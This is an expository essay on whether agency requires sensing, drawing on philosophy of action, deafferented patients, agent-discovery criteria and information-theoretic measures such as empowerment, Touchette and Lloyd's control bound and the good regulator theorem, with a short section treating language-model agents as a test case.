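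States that count as one form a class, and in simple cases the Umwelt is the list of classes. (For worlds with infinitely many states, Ay and Löhr use a more general structure from probability theory, which records the distinctions the agent can make.)

Suppose a robot with a bumper stands in front of a closed door. The door may be locked or unlocked, and its far side may be red or blue, which makes four states. The robot can wait or push. If it waits, its readings are the same in all four states. If it pushes, a locked door presses on the bumper and an unlocked one swings away. Neither action reveals the colour, so the robot's Umwelt has two classes, locked and unlocked. The robot can tell them apart only because it can push.

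An outside observer may separate states that are the same for the agent. In one of Ay and Löhr's examples, the agent can only watch, and each reading is 0 or 1. In state 4, every reading is a fair coin toss, and the world stays there forever. State 1 also gives a fair toss, after which the world moves with equal probability to state 2, which always gives a 0, or state 3, which always gives a 1, and then to state 4. Whether the world starts in state 1 or state 4, all the agent's readings are fair tosses, so the two states are the same for the agent. An observer who knows how the world works would separate them because they lead to different states. Ay and Löhr prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a simpler model of the world that uses only the agent's distinctions would predict its readings perfectly.

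Ay and Löhr consider two extreme cases, a blind actor that affects the world but has no sensors, and a passive observer that has sensors but affects nothing. Having no sensors is equivalent to having one sensor with a single possible reading. The blind actor would always get that reading, whatever the starting state and whatever it did, so all states of the world fall into one class. In Ay and Löhr's terms, the blind actor has no Umwelt. A passive observer can have an Umwelt, provided that the world varies in ways that change its readings.

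This asymmetry depends partly on how the Umwelt is defined. Uexküll wrote that an animal's perceptual world and its "effector world", the world of what it does, together form a closed unit. Ay and Löhr considered defining the two worlds separately and then combining them. If the Umwelt were only their overlap, neither extreme system would have one, but if it included everything in either world, the blind actor would have an Umwelt made up of its own effects. They reject that second result because only an outside observer distinguishes those effects, and nothing inside the blind actor corresponds to them. This seems right for the timer, whose internal state doesn't depend on whether the room is warm or cold.

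The result is about whether a system has a world, or Umwelt, which doesn't yet settle whether it is an agent. The passive observer has an Umwelt even though it does nothing. The definition also ignores the system's actual policy, since it considers only what readings each fixed sequence of actions would produce. If someone attached a thermometer to the timer but its readings didn't affect the switch, the timer would gain an Umwelt and behave exactly as before.

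The conclusion that a system that senses nothing is not an agent requires a further premise, that a system's goal must concern something the system can distinguish. If a heating timer can't distinguish a warm room from a cold one, a warm room can be its owner's goal but hardly its own. This premise is plausible, but someone who is willing to infer a system's goals from its effects has no reason to accept it.

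### Acting without checking the result

Philosophers of action have mostly studied what people do intentionally. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this focus back to Plato and Aristotle, who distinguished such actions from what animals in general can do. The standard cases therefore involve a demanding kind of agency, but they help show how much sensing an action needs.

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978), quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car's movement, because the driver is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so more or less effectively.

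The argument for sensing needs a small change, because a system can pursue a goal without ever correcting an error, as long as it would have corrected one. But the example of the coasting driver doesn't show that a system can be an agent without sensing. If somebody covers the windscreen, the car may roll down the same road at the same speed, but the driver can no longer intervene effectively.

Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside the person. Pupils widen as the light fades. This movement serves a purpose and adjusts to conditions, but the person doesn't do it. So a body can sense a change and adjust to it without the person acting.

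Di Nucci uses guidance to oppose Donald Davidson's view that an action is intentional only if a suitable desire and belief caused it. Davidson himself raised the problem of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that he loses his grip. The right desire and belief cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally, which Di Nucci attributes to the climber's lack of control.

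The guidance theory has trouble explaining quick actions. A dart player can't adjust the dart after releasing it, and the last part of the throw may be too fast to correct, so the theory has to rely on the moment before that, when the player can still see the board and stop. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of the theory also have trouble explaining other habitual and automatic actions, and recommends starting from an inherent difference between actions and mere bodily movements.

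In Davidson's other well-known case, someone presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but doesn't know whether the lower sheets are legible. Davidson held that if the writer is in fact producing ten copies, he is doing so intentionally.

Critics quoted in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) answer that success here is too lucky. One compares the attempt to buying a lottery ticket, and another to an untrained runner's attempt at a four-minute mile. Shepherd and Carter therefore replace the writer with the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003, Pujols batted .359, against a league average of .263. He still failed in almost two attempts out of three, so he can't usually know during a swing that he is getting a hit. But when he does get one, his training and control explain it much better than luck does, so he seems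 to have done it intentionally.

These cases show that an agent can pursue a goal without sensing whether it has succeeded, but the agents in them still sense other things. The writer feels the pen and sees the top sheet, and Pujols watches the ball leave the pitcher's hand. To act without sensing, the writer would have to write with eyes shut and a numb hand.

### People who have lost bodily sensation

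At 19, Ian Waterman, known to researchers as IW, had a viral infection that destroyed the large sensory nerve fibres below his neck. He lost touch and proprioception, the sense of where the body is and how it is moving. His motor nerves still worked, but at first he could not move in any controlled way, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*.

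He taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be. He plans every movement, and even sitting requires his attention. If he has a head cold and can't concentrate, he has to go to bed.

Waterman's early paralysis is strong evidence that a person needs some information about the body to control it. His recovery shows that one sense can substitute for another, though with great difficulty. A second patient, GL, lost the same kinds of sensation from the mouth down. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* records that she never regained the ability to walk unaided and gave up trying because it was so demanding. Sight does not fully replace the lost sensation for Waterman either. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* found that he, GL and a third patient had impaired control of hand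 posture when they grasped and lifted objects.

Waterman learned to move as a child with his senses intact, so he might be drawing on old predictions of how movements feel. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, compared him with a woman who has lacked both large and small sensory fibres since birth. She can't be relying on remembered touch, but she can still guide her movements by sight.

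One experiment, reported in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, also removed visual feedback while Waterman bent and straightened his wrist. Without that feedback, he appears to have no awareness of his hand's position as long as the hand doesn't strike anything and the rest of the arm keeps still. The study found evidence that he controlled the movement partly by position and partly by amplitude. He was clearly acting on purpose, even though he was close to being a blind actor with respect to his wrist. But he had received the experimenters' instructions through other senses, and he had more than twenty years' practice at moving by sight.

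None of these patients lacks every sense. Waterman's balance organs work, and he still feels temperature and muscle fatigue. Early reports described his sense of pain as normal, but *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* notes that later tests found it impaired. The patients show that agency doesn't depend on any one bodily sense, and the wrist experiment shows that a person can act for a while on information gathered earlier. The experiment gives some support to counting the programmed car as an agent, since the car also acts on earlier information, although its designers gathered that information.

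### When the adapting happens in design or training

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that doesn't mention sensors, in which an agent is a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the direction opposite to the one it chose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

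0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. The two figures swap if experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or if the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four. A mouse that adapts will then start choosing left, and this change of policy is the evidence of agency.

The mouse has to be aware of the change, which it might learn about through repeated trials. So some sensing is still needed. Whatever sets the policy must receive information about what actions now do, though it need not receive it while the system is acting.

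This criterion excludes the thermostat, even though it has a sensor. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat responds to a cold room by making it colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts.

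This criterion classifies the timer the same way as the thermostat. On its own, the timer would keep switching at six and nine whatever the heater did, but its owner would have set it differently if the heater had worked differently. Whether a device senses the room's temperature is irrelevant, because the criterion concerns sensitivity to how actions work, not to the current state of the world.

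Whether adaptation in design or training is enough depends on what we want to explain. Kenton and colleagues, who want to detect goal-directed behaviour, argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An engineer who asks why a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees will find much of the answer in its design.

However, crediting a product with agency because its maker adapts it would count too many things as agents. Suppose a plumber cuts a plug to fit a pipe and would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe. The plug and the plumber together meet the criterion, but the plug is no more an agent than the rock is. Adaptation by a maker shows that there is an agent somewhere in the larger system, which in the timer's case includes an owner who can see and feel.

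Evolution is a harder case because no maker observes anything. If human bodies had worked differently, natural selection would have favoured a different spinal reflex. A poorly suited reflex shows up only in which organisms leave offspring. One can call this a sensor in a very broad sense, since it is a state that depends on the environment and influences what later organisms do. If that definition is too broad, natural selection is an example of a process that fits behaviour to its effects without sensing, though it is odd to call it an agent.

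Applying the criterion also requires distinguishing single events, such as the mouse's choice on one trial, from the rules that relate events. Kenton and colleagues suggest using repeated trials to make this distinction concrete. A change that lasts through all the trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, is a change in the rules. The test is much less clear for a system that acts only once.

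### Why sensing is not enough

In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson (1995) imagines weather watchers, beings rooted to the ground that sense the weather, think about it and have hopes about it, but are incapable of any behaviour. He argues that conscious experience, not behaviour, distinguishes the mental, and he offers the weather watchers as minds without behaviour. If such beings are possible, a being can have a rich inner life without acting on its surroundings. They would resemble Ay and Löhr's passive observer, with conscious experience added. Choosing what to think about might count as an act, but it would change nothing outside the weather watcher.

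Behaviour that depends on sensing may not be enough for agency either. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Fred Dretske denied that thermostats and plants are agents, although both respond to their surroundings. As a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a switch. The bend carries information about the temperature, but this explains only why the manufacturer put the strip there, since the strip's shape is enough to explain why the switch closes. The same is true of plants, except that natural selection, not a manufacturer, put the mechanism in place.

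On Dretske's account, learning changes this. If a bird eats a butterfly, becomes ill and then avoids similar ones, the sight of the wing pattern controls the bird's behaviour because of what that pattern indicated in the bird's own past. The meaning of the bird's internal state now helps to explain its behaviour.

Dretske and Kenton and colleagues agree that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but they seem to differ about a system that has learned and then stopped learning. Dretske's account depends on the history that gave the system's internal states their role, and that history remains after learning stops. For Kenton and colleagues, a policy that can no longer adapt is generally not an agent. A drawback of Dretske's requirement is that it appears to exclude a spider building its first web by instinct. *Feedback is central to agency* leaves more room for plants to count as agents, noting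 that a tree reduces growth where it is shaded, regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves, all without any known internal search for a plan.

Tyler Burge sets a lower standard than Dretske by separating sensing from perceiving. A system senses if its internal states vary with conditions around it and have the function of doing so. Perceiving also requires representing the surroundings as being a certain way, which can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, a person sees a plate as staying the same size as it moves away, even though its image on the retina shrinks.

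In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Burge argued that agency is older than perception. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by coordinated beating of its cilia. Burge counts this as primitive agency because the whole organism does it, even though the paramecium perceives nothing by his definition of perception. It still senses its surroundings, so it is not an example of an agent without sensors.

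### Language models as a test case

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argued that language models then lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results, and listed reasons the loop might soon close. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, denied that such models were autonomous agents, mainly because they neither produce themselves nor generate their own norms. Developers now routinely build systems with the missing loop. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) defines an agent as a language model with a context and a set of tools, which receives an observation after each action. In one system from *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a model playing a science game reads a description of its surroundings, takes one action per turn, and has instructions to change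 strategy if the last action failed. The system in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) edits a business record, reads the result and looks for changes it didn't make. It infers a list of rules from those changes and revises the list when the rules change, while the language model itself stays fixed. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, a fixed model may not count as an agent on its own even though the model and its revisable list together do. Lack of sensing is therefore a poor objection to calling these systems agents, but the objections about self-production and norms still stand. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. She counts some AI models as low-level agents but holds that high-level agency requires embodiment.

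### The cases compared

A dagger marks a verdict inferred from the criterion. The other verdicts are the sources' own.

| Case | Corrects errors by feedback? | Has an Umwelt, as Ay and Löhr define it? | Agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion? | Agent for Dretske? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating timer (blind actor) | No† | No | Not alone†; yes with its owner† | No† |
| Car with programmed turns | No | No† | Not alone†; yes with its designers† | No† |
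| Thermostat | Yes | Yes† | Not alone; yes with its designers | No |
| Tree | Yes | Yes† | Unclear† | No |
| Weather watcher (passive observer) | No† | Yes† | No† | No† |
| Ian Waterman | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† |
| Policy trained by reward, then fixed | Only if it uses its readings† | Yes, if its readings vary with the world† | Generally not alone; yes with its training | Arguably† |
| Language model with rules it can revise | Yes† | Yes† | Yes, while it can revise them† | Arguably† |

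## How much does sensing add to what a system can do?

A heating timer and a thermostat can run the same heater, and on an ordinary winter morning the room may end up equally warm with either. The thermostat does better when the weather changes or someone leaves a window open. Researchers have proposed several measures of what a sensor contributes, which give different results because they quantify different things.

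### A limit on what one bit can do

One approach treats control as removing uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) sets a limit on how much uncertainty a controller can remove. A controller in state *C* acts on a system in an uncertain state *X*, leaving it in a new state *X*′. A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees turns a wide range of possible temperatures into a narrow one, so the entropy H(*X*′) is smaller than H(*X*). Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than limiting uncertainty, but regard the ability to do so as a prerequisite.

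Without a sensor, *C* is independent of *X* and their mutual information is zero. With a sensor, *C* depends on *X*, and

H(*X*) − H(*X*′) ≤ *D* + I(*X*;*C*)

Here *D* is the most uncertainty that any one action can remove without sensing, from whatever starting probabilities suit that action best. The proof that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave has four steps:

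1. Suppose the controller is in state *c*. The possible states of the system now have the probabilities Pr(*x*|*c*), and the controller applies one action to them. A controller without a sensor could apply the same action to the same probabilities, so the action removes at most *D*. Therefore H(*X*′|*c*) ≥ H(*X*|*c*) − *D*.
2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(*X*′|*C*) ≥ H(*X*|*C*) − *D*.
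3. Ignoring the controller's state can't make the outcome easier to predict, so H(*X*′) ≥ H(*X*′|*C*).
4. The uncertainty removed is therefore at most H(*X*) − H(*X*|*C*) + *D*, and H(*X*) − H(*X*|*C*) is the mutual information.

Touchette and Lloyd's example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which the controller can only leave or flip. Without a sensor, either action leaves the switch equally likely to be on or off, so *D* is zero and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. With a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, the controller can flip the switch whenever the sensor reads "off", and the switch ends up on 90 percent of the time. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the 0.53 bits removed equal the information the sensor supplied.

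| Available actions | Sensor | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, flip | None | 1 bit |
| Leave, flip | Right 90% of the time | 0.47 bits |
| Leave, flip | Always right | 0 bits |
| Leave, flip, set to on | None | 0 bits |

In the last row, the controller has a third action that turns the switch on whatever its earlier position. This action removes the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor, so sensing adds nothing. Similarly, a machine that drives left until it hits a wall ends up at the wall wherever it started. The value of sensing therefore depends on what the system can do. According to Touchette and Lloyd, the uncertainty that such an action removes has to reappear as entropy elsewhere, in the controller or its surroundings.

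A sensor may fall well short of the limit. If the switch is off 90 percent of the time, a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time carries about 0.21 bits of information about it. But a reading of "on" is then as likely to be wrong as right, and if the system can only leave the switch alone or flip it, using the readings cannot make the final state more predictable.

The bound also measures predictability rather than success. A sensor that is always wrong carries 1 bit, just like one that is always right. A controller that acted on the wrong sensor's readings as if they were correct would turn the switch off every time its owner wanted it on, and H(*X*′) would still be zero. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, which can account for the controller's purpose.

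### When one bit is worth more than one bit

Touchette and Lloyd summarise their result by saying that a bit of information gives at most one bit of extra control. This summary is easy to misread, because *D* is the best that could be achieved without a sensor, not what is actually achieved without one.

For example, suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and a controller has two buttons. Button A moves the dial from 2 to 1 and leaves the other positions alone. Button B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. Without a sensor, pressing either button leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. A sensor that shows only whether the dial is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4) supplies 1 bit of information. The controller can then press A for the lower half and B for the upper half, and the dial always ends at 1.

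Here, 1 bit of sensing removed an extra 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The bound still holds because *D* is 1 bit. If the dial were certain to be at 1 or 2, button A would remove all the uncertainty without a sensor. The sensor detects when a powerful action will work.

### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had stated a related limit in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. By variety he meant the number of distinguishable states, which can also be measured in bits. His law applies when no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A regulator can then cancel different disturbances only by responding to them differently. Measured in bits, the variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

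Touchette and Lloyd's bound leads to the same limit. Under Ashby's condition, no action can remove uncertainty without sensing, so *D* is zero. The mutual information I(*X*;*C*) can't exceed H(*C*), the variety of the controller's states, so at least H(*X*) − H(*C*) of the uncertainty remains. If a dial has eight equally likely positions (3 bits) and the controller can turn it back by zero, one, two or three places (2 bits), at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains even with a perfect sensor.

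Ashby's limit depends on the number of responses, while the mutual information also depends on the quality of the sensor. A regulator with a hundred responses but no sensor gains nothing from having so many. The limit does not apply to the action "set to on", because that action turns two different starting states into one outcome.

### Systems that drift, and actions in series

Some systems amplify small differences, so uncertainty about their state keeps growing. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, a formula that turns each value *x* into the next value *rx*(1 − *x*). At some settings of *r*, the values vary irregularly. Every small adjustment to *r* that their controller could make left the next value more uncertain than the last, so *D* was negative, and a controller without a sensor could only choose the adjustment that added the least uncertainty. If each step doubled the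 range of possible values, a controller would have to gather at least 1 bit of information per step to stop the range from growing.

In one simulation with *r* at about 3.78, Touchette and Lloyd turned feedback on at step 50 and off at step 150. In between, the value stayed near a point at about 0.74 that it would otherwise have moved away from. The irregular swings returned as soon as the feedback stopped.

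The proof above covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes an analogous result for physical entropy when a controller measures and acts repeatedly. Over a series of actions, though, a controller can become correlated with the world without sensing it. Over a day, a heating timer's setting has positive mutual information with the temperature of the room because the heater warms the room. Correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a device senses anything, so Touchette and Lloyd count only the new information that the latest measurement adds to the record of past control.

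### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which concerns how much difference a system could make. It is the capacity of the channel from the system's actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = the maximum of I(*A*;*S*′) over all ways of choosing *A*

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the reading that follows it. Taking the maximum makes empowerment a measure of potential. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the agent need not actually choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more places.

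Suppose an agent can turn a lamp on or off and then gets a reading from a light sensor. If the sensor is always right, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A blind actor in effect always gets the same reading, which carries no information about its actions, so its empowerment is zero even though it can still turn the lamp on and off.

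This result follows from the definition, so it isn't independent evidence that agents need sensors. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an agent's influence counts only to the extent that the agent can observe it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) mentions a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location, so it cannot perceive its own pushing, even though a bystander would see the box move.

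Other versions of the measure replace the reading with the future state of the world. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a mathematical "sensor" limits the measure to the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If a modeller selected the temperature of a room, a device that could run a heater or leave it off would have positive empowerment even without a thermometer. The choice between the two versions depends on whether a system's goals must concern something it can distinguish, which is also the premise of the argument from the Umwelt.

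Sensing before acting can also increase empowerment. Suppose the agent can only flip a switch or leave it as it is, and the switch is equally likely to start on or off. If the agent chooses without looking, the later reading is equally likely to be "on" or "off" whatever it does. Knowing the action alone would not help an observer predict the reading, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If the agent reads the switch first, it can bring about either result, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

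The original definition didn't let an agent respond to readings along the way. Capdepuy extended it in 2011 with directed information, which measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next reading beyond what earlier readings reveal, and adds up these amounts over all rounds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the number of rounds times log₂ of the number of actions as an upper limit for a measure of this type. With two actions and ten rounds, the limit is 10 bits.

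### Plasticity, the same measure in reverse

Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the directed information from an agent's observations to its later actions, which measures how much the observations influence what the agent does. They take the maximum of this quantity over whichever environments they want to consider.

An agent and its environment have the same mathematical form, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. An agent whose actions have no effect on its environment therefore has no empowerment, however capable it is.

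Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities limit each other. Over the same stretch of time, the information passing from actions to observations and the information passing from observations to actions add up to the mutual information between the sequences of actions and observations. With two possible actions, two possible observations and ten rounds, the total can't exceed 10 bits, so when more information passes one way, less can pass the other way.

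They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a random process, such as a coin toss, sets the light, so the mouse can learn the most there. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything new from the light. The lever's control over the light increases gradually from left to right. If the mouse's choice set the light half the time and a fair coin set it otherwise, the light would match the choice 75 percent of the time. If the mouse also made each choice equally often, its choices would account for about 0.19 bits of the light's 1 bit of information.

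Despite appearances, this trade-off is compatible with the switch example, in which sensing made control possible. If a controller flips the switch exactly when a perfect sensor reads "off", the switch's position determines what the controller does. For that policy, the directed information from action to later reading is zero, even though the switch always ends up on, which is complete control by Touchette and Lloyd's measure. Abel and colleagues' trade-off also applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can be highly responsive in one period and influential in the next.

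If an environment always responds the same way to the same history of actions, every agent in it has zero plasticity, because the record of actions already determines every observation. A thermostat in a perfectly regular room would score zero even though its switch depends on its thermometer. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on an agent's memory or internal state instead. An agent that can't remember its whole past can still learn from an environment that is predictable in principle.

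They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This would exclude the heating timer. However, by their mirror result, if the thermostat meets both conditions, so does the room. The proposal therefore gives a reason to require sensing, but it can't identify which side of the boundary is the agent.

### Scrambling what a system has learned

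None of these measures accounts for whether the information matters to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed testing this by breaking the correlation between a system and its surroundings, letting events run on, and measuring how much worse the system does at continuing to exist. The system's semantic information is the information it needs to do as well as it did with the correlation intact.

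They give three informal examples:

- If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are just as likely to be intact a year later.
- A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is much the same an hour later.
- Birds that have hidden food and remember where it is are more likely to die within a year if someone moves them to random forests.

The rocks and the hurricane may be correlated with their surroundings in many ways, but only the birds depend on the correlation.

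Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability as the negative of the entropy of its state after a chosen time. A bacterium is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, so a system that stays alive has to keep its entropy low. They acknowledge that a system can also have low entropy in a state that isn't viable.

Their model is a row of five places, and the food is equally likely to be in any one of them. The agent starts in the middle with exact information about where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats as soon as the food is no more than one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered "death" state that it has almost no chance of leaving.

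Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits. But the agent doesn't need all 2.32 bits of information. It can eat without moving if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it only needs to distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle, whose probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That takes about 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information.

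Dividing 22.1 by 2.32 gives about 9.5 bits of viability for each bit of information held. This is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's limit because the information directs the agent to a place where an action, eating, has a very large effect. The sensor on the four-position dial was worth more than its 1 bit for the same reason. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places. In principle, finding out which place takes only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, while going to the wrong one half the time loses 500,000 joules on average.

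The value of information can also be negative. In a variation of the model, the agent moves away from the food, so scrambling its information helps it.

The 22.1 bits measure the value of information that the agent had at the start, and the model doesn't depend on how the agent got it. Like the self-driving car with a programmed route, the agent can succeed because of what someone or something sensed earlier. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a separate quantity for information acquired along the way, such as a bacterium's measurements of the direction of food. To measure it, they leave the starting correlation unchanged and blur the surroundings' influence on the system at every step. The food model's figures don't cover that case, so they show that information can be very valuable to a system, but not that the system has to do the sensing itself.

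Scrambling a thermostat's temperature readings would leave its owner cold, but the thermostat would presumably last about as long as before. By this test, it has almost no semantic information about the room, even though its sensor works.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

A stronger claim is that a system can't regulate its surroundings without containing some kind of model of them. Conant and Ashby made this claim in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

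Their theorem proves less than that. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it shows that the simplest optimal regulators must be homomorphic images of the system. Roughly, this means that such a regulator's behaviour is a coarse-grained copy of the system's, with each state of the system corresponding to one response. The original version also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's state.

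The switch with three actions illustrates the gap. Suppose a regulator has a perfect sensor and its goal is to have the switch on. When the switch is off, "flip" and "set to on" work equally well, so a regulator that chose between them at random would be optimal. But its response would not be a function of the switch's position, so it wouldn't be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Their theorem excludes it as unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always uses "set to on", so its "model" of the switch has only one state.

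Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They add that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem covers every good regulator, including ones that sense only part of their environment, but it uses a different notion of a model, based on whether an observer can consistently interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment.

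The observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once they are inside. The observer then interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with that agent state in the closed set.

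A simplified thermostat is either heating or idle. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree per step while it is idle. The thermostat switches to idle when it reads 21, to heating when it reads 19, and otherwise stays as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees, its temperature cycles between 19 and 21. At the start of each step, the thermostat is heating only if the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and idle only if the room is at 20 or 21.

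An observer can therefore interpret "heating" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After one more step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer reads 21, the thermostat switches to idle, and the associated belief, "20 or 21", is correct. If it reads 20, the thermostat keeps heating, and the associated belief, "19 or 20", is also correct, though less precise than the reading allows. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to forget information in this way. They prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when such an interpretation exists, with beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met.

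The theorem applies to any good regulator because the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and no sensor readings to distinguish. An observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that everything is within the closed set, but this wouldn't help anyone understand the doorstop. A detective, at the other extreme, questions witnesses, rules out suspects, and changes beliefs with each discovery.

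A heating timer can even have a model that changes over time. If the temperature in a house follows exactly the same course every day, the room is always cold when the timer reads six o'clock and warm when it reads nine. An observer could consistently attribute to the timer the beliefs that the room is cold at six and warm at nine, although the timer takes no readings from the room. Those beliefs would be false on the first day that broke the pattern. So this theorem doesn't show that a regulator needs sensors. Its proof also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to systems involving chance is not straightforward.

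### The boundary comes first

All of these measures require someone to draw a boundary before doing any calculation, along with other choices:

| Measure | What someone has to choose first | Result for a system without sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Touchette and Lloyd's bound | The controller, the system it controls, the available actions | It can still remove up to *D* |
| Empowerment | The actions, the readings, how far ahead to look | Zero |
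| Plasticity | The interface, the stretch of time, the environments to consider | Zero |
| Stored semantic information | The system and its surroundings, the timescale, the starting probabilities, the measure of viability | Positive if it starts with information it needs |
| Virgo and colleagues' model | The boundary, the good set, the closed set within it | A model, which may be trivial |

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explicitly treats empowerment as a property of a given interface between agent and environment, at a given time horizon and resolution.

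Moving the boundary can change the results even if nothing physical changes. Suppose the 90 percent sensor has a display, and an engineer counts the display as part of the system that the controller acts on. The controller reads the display perfectly, so it now has 1 bit of information about the system. The system starts with about 1.47 bits of uncertainty, of which 1 bit concerns the switch and 0.47 bits concern whether the display is right. It still has 1.47 bits after the controller acts, because the display is as unpredictable as before and the switch is in the wrong position one time in ten. The controller therefore removes no uncertainty with 1 bit of information, although it removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty with 0.53 bits of information under the original boundary.

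Where the boundary is drawn also affects which side does the sensing. For example, an artificial pancreas measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat the device as part of the person's environment, so the person stays alive because of information in the environment about their blood glucose. If the device counts as part of the person, one part of the person is monitoring another.

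Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a computer might identify agents automatically by comparing many possible boundaries and timescales and selecting those with the most semantic information. Virgo and colleagues mention studying every possible division of a system, or scoring the divisions numerically. Both papers leave this for future work. Someone would also have to choose the score, and the choice would matter even for a thermostat, which has positive plasticity in a draughty room but almost no semantic information.

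## Is there one correct boundary, or does it depend on the description?

The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of someone feeling their way around a dark room with a stick. If they hold the stick firmly, they feel the furniture at its tip and stop noticing the stick. If they hold it loosely, they feel the stick as an object in the hand. So the stick can be part of the person or part of the world. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the example as evidence that an agent's boundary depends on a choice.

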